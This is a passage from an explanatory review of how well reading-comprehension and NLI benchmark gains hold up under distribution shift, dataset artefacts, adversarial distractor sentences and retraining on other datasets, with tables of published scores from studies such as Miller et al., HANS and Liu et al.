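Miller and colleagues tried to explain the drops by differences in the mix of questions. A system that scores 90 when the answer is a name and 70 otherwise will average 80 on a test where half the answers are names, but 75 on one where a quarter are, although it is no worse at either kind of question. For Reddit, where the actual loss was 14.0 points, this calculation predicts a loss of two to three points from the types of answer, and 1.9 points from how far the grammar of the question differs from that of the sentence with the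 answer.

They also labelled 192 questions from each set by the type of reasoning required. On Reddit, 20.3% of the questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, compared with 8.3% on SQuAD. But differences in the type of reasoning explained almost none of the drop either. The losses were smaller on questions where the crowdworkers agreed on the answer, which suggests that ambiguity plays some part, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

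Even so, systems that did better on SQuAD generally did better on the other sources of text. SQuAD scores account for 97% of the variation in scores on the New York Times, 90% on Reddit and 89% on Amazon. The scores cover a range of about 40 points, however, and much of the fit comes from the difference between very weak and very strong systems. The order is less reliable among systems with similar scores. For example, two ensembles (combinations of several models), AVIQA-v2 and Interactive AoA Reader, scored 85.5 and 85.3 on SQuAD but 70.3 and 63.0 on Amazon reviews. A reader could not have predicted from the SQuAD scores which kinds of text would separate these two systems.

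XLNet, the most striking exception, came first on SQuAD and on the new Wikipedia questions but 34th on the New York Times. Its F1 there was 84.4, and its exact match score fell from 89.9 to 50.9. The gap between the two scores suggests that it often found the right part of the passage but marked the wrong words. Miller and colleagues checked whether unusual punctuation characters caused the drop, but converting them made little difference. XLNet-123, which uses the same kind of network, scored 92.8 F1 and 86.0 exact match on the same articles, so the problem seems to lie in one trained system rather than in the modelling approach.

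### Points gained and errors removed

The slopes above 1 are misleading evidence that progress was faster on Reddit and Amazon than on SQuAD, as BiDAF and BERT-Large show. If we count the points missing from a perfect F1 of 100 as errors, BiDAF had 22.8 points of error on SQuAD and BERT-Large had 7.3, a fall of 68%. The table gives the same comparison for the new test sets.

| Test set | BiDAF F1 | BERT-Large F1 | Gain in points | Fall in errors | People's F1 |
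|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 92.7 | 15.5 | 68% | 95.1 |
| New Wikipedia | 76.5 | 90.8 | 14.3 | 61% | 92.4 |
| New York Times | 73.8 | 90.6 | 16.8 | 64% | 95.0 |
| Reddit | 59.6 | 81.2 | 21.6 | 53% | 92.2 |
| Amazon | 56.2 | 80.8 | 24.6 | 56% | 92.1 |

BERT-Large scored 24.6 points higher than BiDAF on Amazon and 15.5 points higher on SQuAD, but it removed a smaller share of BiDAF's error on Amazon (56%, compared with 68% on SQuAD). BiDAF was 43.8 points short of a perfect score on Amazon but only 22.8 points short on SQuAD, so a 24.6-point gain wasn't possible on SQuAD.

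The gain in points matters most to someone who wants to use the system. If we ignore partial credit, BERT-Large correctly answers roughly 25 more out of every 100 questions about product reviews than BiDAF does. By this measure, the improvement on SQuAD held up elsewhere and was even larger there.

The fall in errors better shows how much of the problem remains. BiDAF made 1.9 times as many errors on Amazon as on SQuAD and BERT-Large made 2.6 times as many, so the SQuAD score had become a worse guide to the error rate on product reviews. BERT-Large closed 87% of the gap between BiDAF and people on SQuAD, but only 69% on Amazon. It was still 11 points behind people on the reviews, although a reader of the leaderboard could reasonably have concluded that reading comprehension was nearly solved.

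Comparing systems with people also supports the earlier explanation for the slope of 0.92. BERT-Large closed 90% of the gap between BiDAF's score and the human score on the new Wikipedia questions, compared with 87% on SQuAD. The human scores are uncertain by about a point, so this difference means little, but there is no sign that progress is smaller on new questions.

Miller and colleagues found that a different scale, the probit, gave straighter lines for Reddit and Amazon. It stretches differences near the top, so a rise from 90 to 95 counts for almost three times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. On this scale, the slopes are 0.83 for Wikipedia, 0.89 for the New York Times, 0.84 for Reddit and 0.95 for Amazon. All four are below 1, which means that gains shrank on other text when measured this way, so whether gains grew or shrank depends on the choice of scale. On either scale, higher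 scores on SQuAD go with higher scores on the other text.

The same pattern appeared, less consistently, when Miller and colleagues tested the systems on SQuAD passages with misleading sentences added, a method Jia and Liang devised in 2017. In the harsher version, which tries up to five sentences and keeps the one that hurts the system most, the slope was 1.51 and SQuAD scores accounted for about 73% of the variation. With one sentence picked at random, the figures were 1.48 and 79%. SQuAD scores therefore predicted performance under attack less well than performance on ordinary text from a new source.

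### Datasets built in other ways

The new test sets differ from SQuAD in their source text, but crowdworkers wrote all the questions in the same way. Other question-answering datasets also differ in who wrote the questions, whether the writers had seen the passage, and how much reasoning an answer takes. In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) tested how well systems transfer between ten such datasets. They trained BERT and an older network called DocQA on 75,000 examples from one dataset at a time and tested them on the others.

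The table shows exact match scores for BERT. The middle column gives the scores of a system trained on SQuAD, which scored 78.0 on SQuAD's development questions. In the last column, each score is from a system trained on that row's dataset.

| Test dataset | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA (crowdworkers' questions about CNN articles) | 31.8 | 46.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions with snippets from Google) | 37.8 | 60.7 |
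| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs) | 11.8 | 24.2 |
| SearchQA (questions from the quiz show Jeopardy! with snippets from Google) | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| WikiHop (artificial queries that combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs) | 4.6 | 52.9 |

SQuAD was often not the best dataset to train on. But even with the best other training dataset for each test, scores were 31.5% lower on average than after training on the test's own dataset. Talmor and Berant conclude that models overfit to their training dataset, though the drop here comes from distribution shift rather than adaptive overfitting.

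The raw scores make the systems look worse than they are, because some of these datasets are hard for people too. The system trained on SQuAD fell from 78.0 on SQuAD to 31.8 on NewsQA, but the published human score on NewsQA is only 46.5. Miller and colleagues point out that existing datasets differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused a drop between them.

One of the experiments isolates the effect of the source text, because TriviaQA offers several sets of passages for the same questions. When tested on snippets from Google, a BERT system trained on such snippets scored 60.7, while one trained on Wikipedia passages for the same questions scored 48.4. Changing only the source of the training passages lowered the score by 12 points, which is consistent with the results for Reddit and Amazon.

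A low score on a dataset that a system wasn't trained on is weak evidence against the modelling approach, as results on WikiHop show. WikiHop's queries are pairs, such as an entity and a relation, instead of ordinary questions, and the best system trained on another dataset scored 12.6. Further training on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples raised the score to about 50, so BERT could handle the task after training on queries in that format.

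BERT's lead over DocQA also changed differently for the SQuAD-trained systems than for the methods retrained on new data. BERT led by 10.0 points when both were trained and tested on SQuAD. With no further training, the SQuAD-trained BERT system led by 8.4 points on NewsQA, which uses news articles, but trailed by 1.1 on SearchQA, which uses web snippets. When Talmor and Berant trained both approaches on each new dataset, BERT led by 9.5 points on NewsQA and 0.9 on SearchQA. They suggest that BERT helps most with text similar to what it saw in pre-training (the initial training on ordinary text), which included Wikipedia. The TriviaQA results support this, as BERT led by 8.5 points with Wikipedia passages and 1.8 with Google snippets.

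### A contest on unseen datasets

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to test systems on unfamiliar datasets. Ten teams trained systems on the same six datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers scored them on twelve others, which included questions about biomedical abstracts, film plots and school textbooks. The teams had sample questions for six of the twelve but did not know which datasets made up the other six. The organisers converted all the datasets to SQuAD's format.

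The winner, Baidu's D-Net, averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve unseen datasets, compared with 61.8 for the organisers' BERT-Large system. On new questions from the six training datasets, the scores were 84.1 and 76.3. D-Net's lead in points was larger on the unseen datasets (10.7 instead of 7.8), but its relative reduction in errors was slightly smaller (28% instead of 33%). The same pattern appears between SQuAD and Amazon. Fisch and colleagues found a very strong correlation between the teams' scores on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and the ranking was mostly the same on each dataset.

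The biggest gains came from better pre-trained networks. The top four teams all used XLNet, while most of the others used BERT. Techniques designed to help systems generalise added much less. One team trained a second network to guess which dataset a question came from, and trained the main model to make this impossible, hoping it would learn features common to all datasets. This added 1.9 F1 points to the smaller version of BERT but only 0.4 to the stronger BERT-Large. Another team gained 0.7 points by also training its model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but Baidu's team found that such extra tasks didn't improve its best model.

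Exposure to the right kind of data did not fully explain D-Net's advantage. Fisch and colleagues further trained BERT-Large on the sample questions from each of the six datasets that had them (674 to 2,948 per dataset). This raised its average score by 4.6 points, but D-Net, which had no such training, still beat it on five of the six.

### Does training on several datasets help?

The contest results can't show this, because every team had the same six training datasets. Talmor and Berant tested it by mixing 15,000 examples from each of five datasets, for a total of 75,000. On unseen datasets, models trained on the mixture scored on average only 3.7% lower than those trained on the best single source. A mixture is therefore a sensible default, since developers usually don't know in advance which source will be best.

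Enlarging the training mixture from about 37,000 to 375,000 examples raised scores on five unseen datasets by 26% on average, though often from a very low base. On DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities, the exact-match score rose from 6.3 to 11.3. On WikiHop it rose only from 12.3 to 13.3, since ordinary questions do little to prepare a system for that dataset's artificial queries.

Talmor and Berant then trained BERT-Large on the mixture of 375,000 examples and compared it with BERT-Large trained only on the target dataset. If the target dataset was not in the mixture, they also trained the mixed model on it afterward. The mixed model did better on all seven target datasets, and the extra data helped most when the target dataset was small. The F1 gain was 13.8 points on a set of Google queries with only about 1,300 training examples, compared with 0.7 on SearchQA and 2.0 on NewsQA.

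It is less clear whether training on varied datasets protects a system from a change of text. Miller and colleagues ran five of the contest's systems on their new test sets. Apple's entry, Delphi, had the highest score of any system on both Reddit (88.0) and Amazon (87.7), well above what its SQuAD score predicted, though still more than four points below people. Several of the others did about as well as SQuAD leaderboard systems with similar SQuAD scores. One BERT system from the contest scored 93.4 on SQuAD and 82.9 on Amazon, while a BERT system from the leaderboard scored 93.3 and 82.5, so training on six datasets gave the contest system almost no advantage on product reviews. Delphi's team had also chosen its mix of examples carefully and added passages with no answer, so its higher scores may not be due to the number of datasets.

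### Twenty years of one test set for names

Researchers have run a similar test on CoNLL-2003, a much older benchmark and the standard one for named entity recognition in English. Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in text and sorting them by type. The benchmark comes from a 2003 contest in which systems had to label people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, gives an example sentence in which "Ekeus" is a person, "U.N." an organisation and "Baghdad" a location.

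The test articles are Reuters news stories from December 1996, and researchers had reused them for almost 20 years. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, built a new test set of the same size from Reuters stories of 5 to 7 December 2020. They labelled the names by hand and mixed in some of the old articles to check that their labelling followed the original rules. Their labels on these articles matched the original ones with an F1 of 95.5. They tested more than 20 models from 2005 to 2020, all trained on the original training data. The table shows the F1 scores of six of them.

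| Model | 1996 news | 2020 news |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford NLP | 88.3 | 76.6 |
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 72.6 |
| Pooled Flair | 93.2 | 88.8 |
| BERT-Large | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 |

The slope across all the models was 2.7, so a one-point gain on the old test went with a gain of almost three points on the new one. Liu and Ritter take this as evidence against adaptive overfitting, which should produce a slope below 1. They also suggest that the old test set understated two decades of progress.

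The argument is weaker here than for SQuAD. The text hardly changed for the new Wikipedia questions, so little could have masked overfitting. Here the text is 24 years newer, and the later models also handle modern news better, which could mask some overfitting to the old test set.

Liu and Ritter therefore ran a second check, shuffling the original articles into new training, development and test sets and retraining 17 models. Models overfitted to the old test articles should do worse on the new test set, but 15 of the 17 did better. Liu and Ritter acknowledge that, with only one shuffle, the new test set may simply have been easier. There is reason to expect this, because nearly all the old test articles came from three days in December 1996, and shuffling put some stories from those days into the training set. The check makes severe overfitting unlikely but can't rule out a small amount.

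Liu and Ritter attribute most of the drops to the age of the models' pre-training text. They tested this with ELMo, an older method that learns to represent words from unlabelled text. Its usual version was trained on news from about 2007 to 2011. When they trained it on news from 2016 to 2019 instead, its score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on the 1996 articles barely changed. The evidence is weaker for RoBERTa. They gave its smaller version extra training on news from a single year, separately for each year from 2007 to 2019. Scores on 2020 news tended to be higher with later years, but ranged only from 92.7 to 93.3. Newer designs and larger models also lost less, so the age of the text is only part of the explanation.

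The old ranking could badly mislead someone choosing between models. Pooled Flair beat RoBERTa-Large by 0.4 points on the 1996 articles but trailed it by 4.5 on the 2020 ones. BiLSTM-CRF led BiLSTM-CNN-CRF, a close relative that also processes words letter by letter, by 0.8 points on the old articles but trailed it by almost 12 on modern news.

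## Scoring well through patterns in the dataset

Miller and colleagues created their new questions using SQuAD's procedure, so any habits that the procedure encourages in crowdworkers should appear in both sets. If those habits leave clues to the answers, a system can use the clues in both sets and keep its score on the new questions, even if it does little real reading. Researchers call such a clue a dataset artefact, meaning a pattern that comes from how people built the dataset and lets a system predict answers without the intended skill.

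### How the clues get in

A question about a church has to name the church even when SQuAD's crowdworkers use their own words, and the answer is usually close to that name in the passage. The question also tends to indicate the type of answer, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when".

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give an example of a question that a program can answer using only the expected answer type and the words near each candidate answer. The question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage describes building work on palaces and churches in general, then gives 1677–1683 for Krasinski Palace, 1677–1696 for Wilanow Palace and 1688–1692 for St. Kazimierz Church. The word "When" narrows the candidates to the three date ranges. The correct one is next to "St. Kazimierz Church",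 so a program can find it without working out how the sentences are related.

The rule fails when a wrong answer has the right type and is close to words from the question. For example, one passage contains the dates of Fresno's record high and record low temperatures. When asked for the date of the record low, the researchers' own system, FastQA, gave the date of the record high.

FastQA is a fairly simple neural network. A basic version, which processed the passage without any information about the question, scored an F1 of 58.2 on SQuAD's development set. Marking each passage word that also appears in the question raised this to 71.8. With a few more additions, FastQA reached 77.1 on the hidden test set, almost level with the more complicated BiDAF at 77.3. Weissenborn and colleagues then checked a sample of its answers by hand and found that the rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers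 and 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that the system follows the rule, because a careful reader would also get most of the 44 right.

Crowdworkers leave more clues when they write whole statements. In natural language inference (NLI), a system takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For SNLI, a large NLI dataset, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers often took the same shortcuts, such as adding words like "nobody" to write contradictions and adding a purpose or a cause to write neutral hypotheses. The instructions' example of entailment turned dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors",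 and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment.

### Hiding part of the input

If the clues are strong enough, a model should do well even without information that the task supposedly requires. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

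Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did the same for reading comprehension. They hid the question by pairing passages with random questions, and hid the passage by replacing it with random words and scattering the possible answers among them. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for three benchmarks on which systems fill in a missing word or name. The models differ between benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

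| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN (news stories) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (pairs of news articles) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

On the children's book questions, the model scored higher without the story than with it. SQuAD did well on this test, and Kaushik and Lipton say it was designed with unusual care. But withholding the question or the passage can't reveal the rule that solves the church question, because that rule needs both.

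### Making the clue misleading

To test for that rule, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to each passage that shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose answer is Prague, the steps are:

1. Change the names, numbers and other key words in the question, so "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
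2. Pick a false answer of the right type, here "Chicago".
3. Combine the two into a statement.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen SQuAD models by adding a sentence to the passage, such as "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." They had up to five such sentences for each question. When they used the one that hurt each model most, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they examined more closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

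McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a similar test for models trained on MNLI, called HANS. It targets three rules that usually work on MNLI but are not valid:

- **Word overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. This fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors."
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced."
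- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause inside it. This fails for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept."

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rules give the right answer for half of them. A model that always follows the rules would score 100% on that half and 0% on the other. The last three columns of the table show accuracy on the pairs where the rules fail, for which guessing would give 50%.

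| Model | MNLI | HANS, rules work | Overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (recurrent network) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

MNLI does little to discourage models from learning the overlap rule, since 2,158 of its training examples fit the rule and only 261 contradict it. The problem also persisted after these models. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its baseline models, fine-tuned on MNLI, still answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples.

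HANS scores vary a lot between training runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training averaged 9.5% on the pairs where the overlap rule fails, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three runs. A single run of each method is therefore not enough to tell which of two methods relies less on the rule.

### Five datasets and one model

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) ran several tests of the smaller version of BERT on five datasets: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, NewsQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and QuAC (questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles). In one test, they replaced a share of the training answers with random words from the same passage. The table shows F1 scores. The last three columns cover only questions that have an answer.

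| Test dataset | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on same dataset | Same, no wrong answers added | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 78.5 | 73.9 | 32.1 |
| TriviaQA | 46.7 | 58.7 | 46.8 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Natural Questions | 48.7 | 73.5 | 70.6 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 33.3 | 20.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| NewsQA | 41.1 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 30.2 | 2.0 |

Every system did worse on datasets it had not trained on, as in Talmor and Berant's experiments. More of the five systems answered a question correctly when it shared more words with its passage, so word overlap seems to be a useful clue across datasets.

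Sen and Saffari find it suspicious that a model still scored 32.1 on SQuAD after training on 90% wrong answers, and conclude that some of the questions must be trivial. This is weak evidence, because thousands of correct answers remained in the training set and random errors don't push a model towards any particular wrong rule. The two datasets where scores held up best also have by far the shortest passages, averaging about 100 words compared with 400 to 750 in the others, so they contain fewer possible wrong answers.

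With the question deleted, the system scored 49.5. A model can score about the same on SQuAD 2.0 by declining to answer every question, so this result is weaker evidence against the dataset than it seems.

The clearest artefact they found concerns negation. When they inserted "not" or "never" into the questions, systems trained on the other four datasets often kept giving the original answer, while the SQuAD system almost never did. The SQuAD system could have done this without understanding negation, by declining to answer whenever a question contained one of these words, because 85% of SQuAD's training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" have no answer.

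### When an artefact explains a gain

Most of these results concern individual scores, but a leaderboard gain is the difference between two scores. Suppose a clue reveals the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and two models both exploit it fully. If one also answers 30 of the remaining questions correctly and the other 35, they score 80 and 85. The clue makes both models look better than they are, but it contributes nothing to the five-point gain.

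An unintended clue in the dataset explains a gain only if the new model exploits it better than the old one does. If so, the new model's lead should shrink or disappear on questions where the clue doesn't help, or after retraining on data where the clue is unreliable. If the clue lies in one part of the input, much of the lead should remain when the models see only that part. Several of the studies above include such comparisons, but mostly use them to make a point about score levels.

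Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The table compares Decomposable Attention with the stronger DIIN on MNLI.

| MNLI examples | Decomposable Attention | DIIN | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.0% | 77.0% | 5.0 |
| Easy | 85.3% | 87.6% | 2.3 |
| Hard | 55.8% | 64.1% | 8.3 |

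Both models do much better on easy examples, so the artefact raises both scores. But DIIN's gain is larger on hard examples (8.3 points) than on easy ones (2.3 points). Easy examples make up 53.9% of the test, so they contribute about 1.2 points to the overall gain (0.539 × 2.3), and hard examples contribute about 3.8 (0.461 × 8.3). There was more room to improve on the hard examples, and DIIN removed a similar share of the errors on both (19% on hard examples and 16% on easy ones). Even so, better use of clues in the hypothesis can't explain most of its lead. Some of the lead could still come from clues that this classifier can't detect, such as word overlap between the two sentences.

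McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples in the style of HANS, half of which break the word-overlap rules. BERT led ESIM by 6.8 points on the ordinary MNLI test both before and after this change, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on these rules. Decomposable Attention's lead over SPINN, however, fell from 5.4 points to 2.1. Decomposable Attention has no access to word order, which hurts its score little on ordinary MNLI because overlap is usually a good guide there. More than half of its lead disappeared once overlap became a less reliable guide in the training data, though the added examples lowered both models' scores.

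Clues can account for even more of a gain. On Children's Book Test questions with a missing name, Kaushik and Lipton found that the Gated Attention Reader scored 74.9% and a memory network scored 35.0%. With the story replaced by random words, the models still scored 50.6% and 29.1%, so 21.5 points of the original 39.9-point lead remained. For missing common nouns, 21.6 of 33.1 points remained. This is why Kaushik and Lipton want papers to report such baselines alongside any improvement. If a new component is meant to match questions with passages better, a reader can't tell without these baselines whether better matching raised the score.

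The best evidence for SQuAD comes from *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025), which tested ten models trained on SQuAD for reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, the paper measured how much a model's accuracy fell on questions that the shortcut can't solve. Models with higher SQuAD scores mostly relied on shortcuts less (Kendall's τ was 0.70). BERT-Base had an exact match score of 81.0 and an average drop of 7.2%, while the best model, a version of ELECTRA, had 89.3 and 3.6%. ELECTRA's error rate was 43% lower and its drop was about half as large, so the improvement seems at least as large on questions that the shortcuts can't solve.

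Small leads are less reliable. In a milder version of their test, Jia and Liang added one randomly chosen misleading sentence to each passage. This reversed the order in 33 of the 120 possible pairs among their sixteen models. The ReasoNet ensemble led the single-model Mnemonic Reader by 2.6 points on the original passages but trailed it by 6.2 with the added sentences.

Testing on another question-answering dataset doesn't necessarily show whether a gain comes from shortcuts, because datasets share them. When Štefánik and colleagues trained the same network on TriviaQA or SearchQA instead of SQuAD, it relied on the shortcuts about five times as much. A gain that holds on both SQuAD and TriviaQA could therefore still come from a shortcut present in both.

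### Are these tests fair?

People use clues too, but they don't seem to depend on them as heavily as the models did. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) points out that candidates in language exams may be able to answer some questions from general knowledge, without reading the passage. Looking near words from the question is also a sensible way to find an answer. But on HANS, crowdworkers scored 75% where the rules work and 77% where they fail, and trained linguists scored 97% overall.

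Adversarial tests can also exaggerate a weakness. Jia and Liang's main test keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so a single mistake lowers the score. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on this test, but only to 89.2 when one randomly chosen sentence was added to the passage. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that absolute scores are meaningless as measures of ability when a test set consists entirely of questions that some target model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, however good it is, and similar models will also do badly.

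It may also be unfair to fault a model for failing at something its training data didn't cover. After the extra training described above, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. But this kind of training can replace one shortcut with another. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with misleading sentences at the end, which raised its F1 on their test from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the sentences to the beginning and changed the false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the false answers used in retraining.

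Bowman's main complaint is that researchers kept citing the 2017 results as if they described current systems. The table gives F1 scores for the best model that Jia and Liang tested and for two later pre-trained models.

| Model | Year | SQuAD | Worst added sentence | Random added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

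From ReasoNet to XLNet, errors fell by 42% on SQuAD, by 49% when the most damaging misleading sentence was added to each passage, and by 54% when a random misleading sentence was added. If the later models had improved on SQuAD by relying more on word overlap, the misleading sentences should have lowered their scores more. The weakness had shrunk but not disappeared, since XLNet still scored about 12 points below people on the random-sentence version.

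### Shortcuts in recent language models

Today's language models usually answer without any training on a particular benchmark's examples, so they have less opportunity to learn its quirks. However, they may have seen the benchmark in their pre-training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting all the nouns from NLI examples. They measured the share of above-chance performance that remained:

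R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (score on intact text − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on intact MNLI examples, where chance is 33.3%, and had an R of 70, so it still got about 72% right with all nouns removed. The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%).

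Memorisation could produce the same pattern, since MNLI is old and widely copied. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote 168 hypotheses in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid its best-known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. With nouns removed from the examples, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). The researchers then kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and similar words that often signal a contradiction. All seven models tested this way now kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. The models could not have memorised these examples, so they must have been using clues in the wording.

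These experiments show that the models fall back on clues when the text is damaged, but not that they need the clues when it is intact. On the undamaged new examples, accuracy was 93–98% without the usual clues and 98–100% with them, and no model's accuracy differed by more than five points. However, the new examples were easy, and most were checked by only one person. The only OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

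Clues can also hide the gain from using a larger model. OLMo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The larger version scored only half a point higher on MNLI (89.3% vs. 88.8%), but ten points higher on ANLI (61.6% vs. 51.4%).

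## Retraining the same methods on other datasets

Someone who needs a question-answering system for news articles is more likely to take a method that did well on SQuAD and train it on questions about news than to train it on SQuAD itself. The poor transfer of SQuAD-trained systems then matters little to them, but they do need the method to outperform other methods trained on the same news data.

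Liu and colleagues tested whether leaderboard gains hold on other datasets, using 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020 and 32 question-answering benchmarks. They trained every approach on each benchmark's training questions and scored it on that benchmark's held-out questions. They repeated this six times, once with the hyperparameters used for SQuAD and five times with random ones, for a total of 3,840 training runs. They conclude that the improvements hold broadly, despite years of intense focus on a few benchmarks.

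Ten of the approaches, including BiDAF, predate BERT and use no pretrained network, and the other ten are BERT and its successors. Exact match scores on SQuAD's development set range from 64.9 for RaSoR, a network from 2016, to 89.1 for the largest version of ALBERT.

### How to measure whether two benchmarks agree

Let A be a set of approaches, and let Eval(a, B) be the score of approach a after training and testing on benchmark B. The concurrence of two benchmarks is the correlation between their scores across all the approaches in A:

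Concur(B₁, B₂; A, Eval) = Corr( Eval(a, B₁), Eval(a, B₂) )

Concurrence depends on A, so two benchmarks can agree well about one set of approaches and badly about another.

Liu and colleagues report two kinds of correlation. Pearson's r measures how close the scores lie to a straight line. Kendall's τ uses only the order of the scores. To calculate it, we go through every pair of approaches and check whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are reversed and there are n approaches, then

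τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose four models score 70, 72, 80 and 85 on SQuAD and 41, 39, 50 and 56 on a benchmark about news. Only the first two models swap places, so five of the six pairs keep their order and τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The drop of about 30 points in every score doesn't affect τ. A complete reversal would give −1, and two unrelated rankings would give about 0.

Twenty approaches form 190 pairs. About 12 pairs change order at a τ of 0.87, and about 29 do at a τ of 0.69. As a rough guide, Liu and colleagues treat values above 0.80 as high.

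### Results on other datasets

The main comparison is between SQuAD and five other datasets with human-written questions: NewsQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, DROP and QAMR (whose questions are each about a single sentence). The table gives τ between SQuAD and each of these datasets, as well as some less ordinary benchmarks. All values are calculated from the scores that Liu and colleagues published for each approach.

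| Benchmark compared with SQuAD | All 20 approaches | 10 without pretraining | 10 pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five human-written datasets | 0.87 (average) | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| SQuAD with 20,000 training examples | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| SQuAD with 1,000 training examples | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| CNN (missing names in news summaries) | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news, easy questions removed) | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
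| WikidataSyntheticQA (generated from a database of facts) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| FuzzySyntheticQA (random words) | −0.27 | 0.78 | −0.24 |

On the human-written datasets, about 13 of the 190 pairs change order on average. This is strong agreement for datasets that range from real Google searches to questions that combine facts from two paragraphs.

Results on DROP agree with results on SQuAD less than those on the other four datasets do, probably because crowdworkers had to write DROP questions that a BiDAF system trained on SQuAD could not answer. On a graph of DROP scores against SQuAD scores, the older approaches and the pretrained ones fall along separate lines.

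### Big steps and small ones

The 20 approaches span 24 points, far more than the typical gain in a paper, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. There is also a large gap between the best approach without pretraining, which scores 73.0 on SQuAD, and the worst pretrained one, which scores 81.5. Of the 190 pairs of approaches, 100 have one approach on each side of this gap.

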